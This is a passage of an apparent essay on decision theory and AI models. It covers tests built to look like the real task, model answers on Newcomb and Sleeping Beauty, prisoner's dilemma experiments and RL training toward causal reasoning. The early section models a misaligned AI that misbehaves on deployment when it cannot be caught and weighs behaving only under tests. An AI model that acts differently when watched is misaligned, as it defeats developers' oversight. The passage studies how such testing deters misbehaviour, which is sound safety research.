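They also show that their result requires the agent's counterparts to make their random choices independently, so it does not cover instances that share a random seed.

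### Tests that look like the real task

A developer who tests a model before deploying it resembles Newcomb's predictor, and actually runs the simulation. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies a developer who wants an AI system to perform a task but suspects that it has different goals. The developer can't punish the system or restrict what it does. Instead, the developer simulates the task and makes sure that the system can't tell, or remember, whether it is facing a test or the real task. Such tests can expose a misaligned system, and the prospect of being tested can also lead one to act as the developer wants.

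An original example shows how this deterrence could work. A misaligned AI gets 5 if it misbehaves on the real task and 1 if it does the task properly. The developer first runs n tests that look the same as the task and deploys the AI only if it passes them all. Otherwise it gets nothing. If it misbehaves with probability q on each occasion, its expected payoff is

(1 − q)ⁿ × (1 + 4q)

With no tests, the AI always misbehaves. With one test, its best plan is to misbehave with probability 3/8, which gives an expected payoff of about 1.56. With four or more tests, its best plan is never to misbehave.

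The AI is in much the same position as the absent-minded driver, since its best action differs between the tests and the real task but it can't tell them apart. If it expects to behave on every other occasion, it has credence 1/(n + 1) that this is the real task. Misbehaving gains 4 in the real task and loses 1 in a test, so a causal reasoner also behaves when n is at least 4. Halfers and thirders agree here, because there is only one possible course of events if the AI always behaves.

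The deterrent works only if the AI cannot tell the task from a test and an instance under test cares about what a later instance achieves. An instance that cared only about its own run would have nothing to lose by misbehaving.

### What language models say

None of this shows which theory, if any, a real system follows. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal test from early 2026, asked seven language models, each from a different developer, for their "personal" answers to Newcomb's problem and Sleeping Beauty. The models included Kimi K2.5, Grok 4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. All seven took one box and gave heads a credence of 1/3. If they took one box for evidential reasons, the combination is exploitable.

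Their other answers fit evidential decision theory less well. In the Smoking Lesion problem, a genetic lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. On a simple evidential view, a person who would enjoy smoking should still abstain, because smoking is a sign of the lesion. All six models that answered chose to smoke.

The test also cut the possible prize in the opaque box from $1,000,000 to $1,001. With a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time, taking one box yields about $991 on average and taking both yields about $1,010, so an evidential reasoner should take both. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to both boxes, but Grok still took one after making the same calculation as DeepSeek. The other models that still took one box may have assumed a better predictor, since one box is the better choice when accuracy is above 99.95 per cent.

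The post suggests that the models are closest to functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent chooses as if it were setting its decision procedure's output everywhere the procedure runs. It calls their combination of FDT with thirding very good news, but I am less sure. In the thousand-instance example, an FDT agent that judges its policy from before the coin toss approves up to 1,000, whatever answer it gives to the Sleeping Beauty problem. If it instead adopts a thirder's credences first and then counts every instance's gains, it approves up to 1,000,000.

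The answers are also easy to change. The post used a few informal prompts, and its author sometimes persuaded Claude to become a double-halfer with 55 per cent confidence. In another informal test, Claude Fable took both boxes by default but only one when the prompt told it to ignore philosophers' opinions.

DTBench is a more systematic test. According to Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, it has 407 questions with correct answers, such as what a given theory recommends, and 130 about a model's own attitudes. Answering the first kind well shows only that a model understands the theories. Anthropic's index of conceptual reasoning, published in August 2026, includes the questions with correct answers but not those about attitudes.

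The two scores tend to rise together. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models had attitudes more favourable to evidential decision theory. Researchers who work on the benchmark later reported correlations of 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's, and could not explain the difference. But most of the benchmark's questions don't distinguish EDT from FDT, and some measure neither.

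A comment under *Opus 4.7 Part 1* gives an example of a misleading attitude question. An AI assistant notices that a program its user has written will produce an agent that acts more like a causal reasoner than an evidential one, and the question is whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 answered "No" all four times. That counts as the causal answer, but someone who rejects causal decision theory could easily give it too.

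### How they choose

Kundu and colleagues tested models' choices instead of their opinions by having nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar the other player was to it, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, and collected ten decisions from each model at each similarity level. Six models always defected at 0 per cent, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

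The remaining models varied considerably. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity and tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whom it could not influence, which is causal reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 per cent of its decisions at a similarity of 80 per cent, but in none at higher levels. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

The written reasoning of the models that cooperated suggests that they did so mainly out of self-interest, because they expected a similar player to make the same choice. This resembles evidential decision theory, but other results make it doubtful that the models were following the theory closely. Three models cooperated even when told that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise.

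Kundu and colleagues describe the more regular behaviour with a number b for each pair of players, the probability that the second player makes the same change if the first departs from its current strategy. In standard game theory, b is 0. For an evidential reasoner facing an exact copy, it is 1. If cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, the player does better by cooperating when b is above 1/2.

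They also prove that if n players share the same b, the payoff from any stable strategy is below that of the best common strategy by at most 1 − bⁿ⁻¹ times the range of payoffs. With b at 0.999, this limit is 0.1 per cent of the range for two players and about 63 per cent for 1,000 players (both percentages are original calculations), so the guarantee is weak for a large group even if every pair is nearly identical. In the experiments, cooperation also became much harder with more than two players.

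These games test only how a model chooses. The other player exists in every case, so halfers and thirders have the same beliefs, and a model's cooperation is no evidence of which belief rule it would use in a bet like the one with a thousand instances.

### How training can favour one theory

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports training Kimi K2.6 against copies of itself in prisoner's dilemmas where each copy could give up 1 point to give the other 2. The experimenters graded each of the 16 runs for a prompt by the points it would earn on average against the other 15, and reinforced runs that scored above the group's average.

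Within any mixed group, a run that defects scores 17/15 points more than one that cooperates. (This figure is original to this report.) If all 16 runs cooperate, each earns a point, but none scores above the average, so training doesn't reinforce cooperation. The model learned to defect, although the runs earn nothing if they all defect.

The change extended beyond the game. After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from the evidential option to the causal one and 2 moved the other way. According to the post, the experimenters designed the training to make the effect easy to see, and pressure towards causal reasoning may be much weaker in ordinary multi-agent training. For comparison, the experimenters asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which theory they preferred, and each chose FDT all 100 times.

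With a different reward, the model could learn a different mistake. In the calculator example, reinforcement learning might count copies twice if each copy were rewarded for the whole group's winnings. That result depends on the copies making the same random choices while they learn. If we assume the same for the thousand-instance example, then on tails all 1,000 instances approve or all refuse. The trainer must decide whether to reward each instance for its own gain or for the total, and whether to add up the instances' learning signals after each toss or average them. The table gives the value of L below which the model learns to approve.

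| Reward for each instance | Signals added up | Signals averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Its own gain | 1,000 | 1 |
| The group's total | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

These are the limits of the four pairings. Adding up the signals has the same effect as thirding, and rewarding the total has the same effect as evidential choice, although the model need not have any beliefs about the coin. If the instances make their random choices separately, rewarding the total no longer has this effect on average, because the other instances' gains don't depend on what this one does. Both rows then have limits of 1,000 and 1, the same as those of a causal thirder and a causal double-halfer. (This comparison is original.)
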